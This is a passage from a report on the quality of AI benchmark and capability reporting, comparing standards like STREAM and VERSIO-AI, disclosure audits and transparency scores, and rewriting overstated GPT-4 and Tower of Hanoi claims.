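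| STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | Developers' reports on chemical and biological tests | 28 criteria covering the threat, grading, elicitation, uncertainty, baselines and interpretation |
| Human-baseline checklist (Wei and colleagues) | Comparisons between models and people | Rigorous design and open reporting of human scores |

STREAM also requires developers who report human baselines to describe who the participants were, how they were recruited, what they scored, how their test differed from the model's, and what the testers did to get the participants' best performance. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to say which bar candidates GPT-4 had outscored.

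The standards have different gaps. VERSIO-AI has no item on contamination or faulty answer keys, and STREAM has no separate criterion for contamination. Bean and colleagues cover contamination but do not ask for the model version or test date, because they wrote for people who build tests. None of the three requires an independent rerun. Ganhotra would fill some of the gaps with an "audit trail" for every published score. The trail would include what reviewers removed from the benchmark, which unstated details the tests require, what the designers did to limit leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions.

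A report can also meet every STREAM criterion and still describe a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues say so, and warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

A more basic problem with VERSIO-AI is that its creators have published two different rules for rejecting a paper without review. Under the rule in their article, journals would reject a paper that does not give the exact model version, say whether reasoning was on (if the model has that option), or describe the model's capability level accurately. Under the rule in their template for journals, they would instead reject a paper that omits the version or the test date. More than four in five of the papers VERSIO-AI's creators read in full gave no test date, so the choice of rule matters a great deal. The creators acknowledge that they have not yet reconciled the two.

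### Do the standards work?

Plenty of evidence shows that reporting is poor, but very little shows that checklists improve it. Reed and colleagues checked the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM reporting standard. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report partly met the criterion, but none met the other seven. For example, none gave a sample question or said what result would have disproved its conclusions. Google gave confidence intervals for the virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals, so all three could improve by copying each other. The companies published these reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison can't show whether the standard changes what companies do.

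Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 36 of 3,052 academic papers (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to the model they tested. The share rose from 0.6% of papers published in 2023 to 3% in 2026, but VERSIO-AI is too new to explain most of that rise.

Medicine offers a rough comparison because it already has several reporting guidelines for AI studies. In the same data, 28% of medical papers gave a test date, compared with 5% of coding papers, but only 1.3% disclosed every relevant setting, compared with 2.4% of coding papers. The guidelines may have encouraged researchers to report dates, but the two fields differ in many other ways, and the guidelines mostly cover clinical trials, diagnostic studies and prediction models, not tests of ordinary chatbots.

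Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in 2028, and they accept that an improvement would not prove that the VERSIO-AI checklist caused it. Journals could test the checklist's effect by requiring it for a random half of submissions. Researchers who did not know which half a paper came from could then try to rerun its test and judge whether its abstract overstated the result.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, seems to show that voluntary openness is declining. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 37 of 2023. But the team had changed many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored only 14. Six companies included in both years also scored lower, by between two points (Amazon) and 37 (Mistral), though the new indicators affected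 those scores too. The rise from 2023 to 2024 was also partly due to a change of method, because in 2024 companies could submit information they had never published.

Some of the decline is real. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. However, only four of the 100 indicators are about capabilities, so the average is weak evidence about how well companies report capability tests. More relevantly, no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

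### Cost, secrecy and dangerous details

Most of these steps would add little work. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that their three essential items would add about 500 characters to a typical paper. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM for staff working to tight commercial deadlines, and found that a few sentences were enough for many of its criteria.

Epoch AI's tests on unsolved Erdős problems cost over $220,000, and few universities could afford to rerun them. It would be reasonable to expect a full independent rerun only for claims that affect important decisions, such as whether to release a dangerous model. For other claims, publishing the raw outputs would at least let outsiders check the marking. Gringras and Salahshoor also suggest that research funders pay for access to better models.

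Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some methods secret, but they often withhold more than they need to. Ganhotra gives the example of OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. OpenAI disclosed nothing about what the benchmark contained or how it had checked the tasks. If there were 200 independent tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. With 2,000 tasks, the same gap would be strong evidence of improvement. OpenAI could report the number of tasks without helping a competitor.

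Publishing test questions can ruin a benchmark, because developers may train on them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper on who controls AI testing, recommends disclosing how the designers chose and checked the questions, what qualifications they had, and when they last updated the test, while keeping the questions private if necessary. This advice is sensible, but FrontierMath's private questions contained many errors that few outsiders could have noticed. Designers of private tests should therefore let independent experts check a random sample in confidence, and publish questions once they stop using them.

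The most serious objection to detailed reporting is that it could help someone make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave the dangerous details out of the report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Readers then have to trust the independent body, but that is better than relying on the developer alone.

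Much of what current reports leave out would not be dangerous to publish. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but no sample question. Reed and colleagues note that readers cannot tell whether the test required a model to recall facts or to plan. A redacted sample question would have made that clear. An error bar would also have been useful, since the standard error on 33 questions can be almost nine percentage points.

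### Two claims rewritten

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 placed its bar exam score "around the top 10% of test takers". A more accurate version would be:

GPT-4 scored about 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam in early 2023, enough to pass in every state that used the exam. Outside researchers, rather than official graders, marked the essays. The score placed GPT-4 above about 90% of February candidates in Illinois, many of whom had failed before, and 68% of July candidates. The exam did not test whether GPT-4 could do a lawyer's job.

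Apple's researchers concluded from their puzzles that current reasoning models "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". For Tower of Hanoi, their results support a narrower claim:

In tests published in June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning and no tools solved nearly all five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, a little under 80% of seven-disk puzzles and almost no eight-disk puzzles. It made 25 attempts at each size, and a single illegal move counted as failure. The tests did not show whether the failures came from faulty reasoning or from slips in writing out a long answer, and they did not include people for comparison. Newer models would need to be tested separately.

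Both versions are much too long for a headline, but an accurate headline can be short. "GPT-4 passes simulated bar exam" and "Claude 3.7 Sonnet fails eight-disk puzzle without tools" would have been fair.
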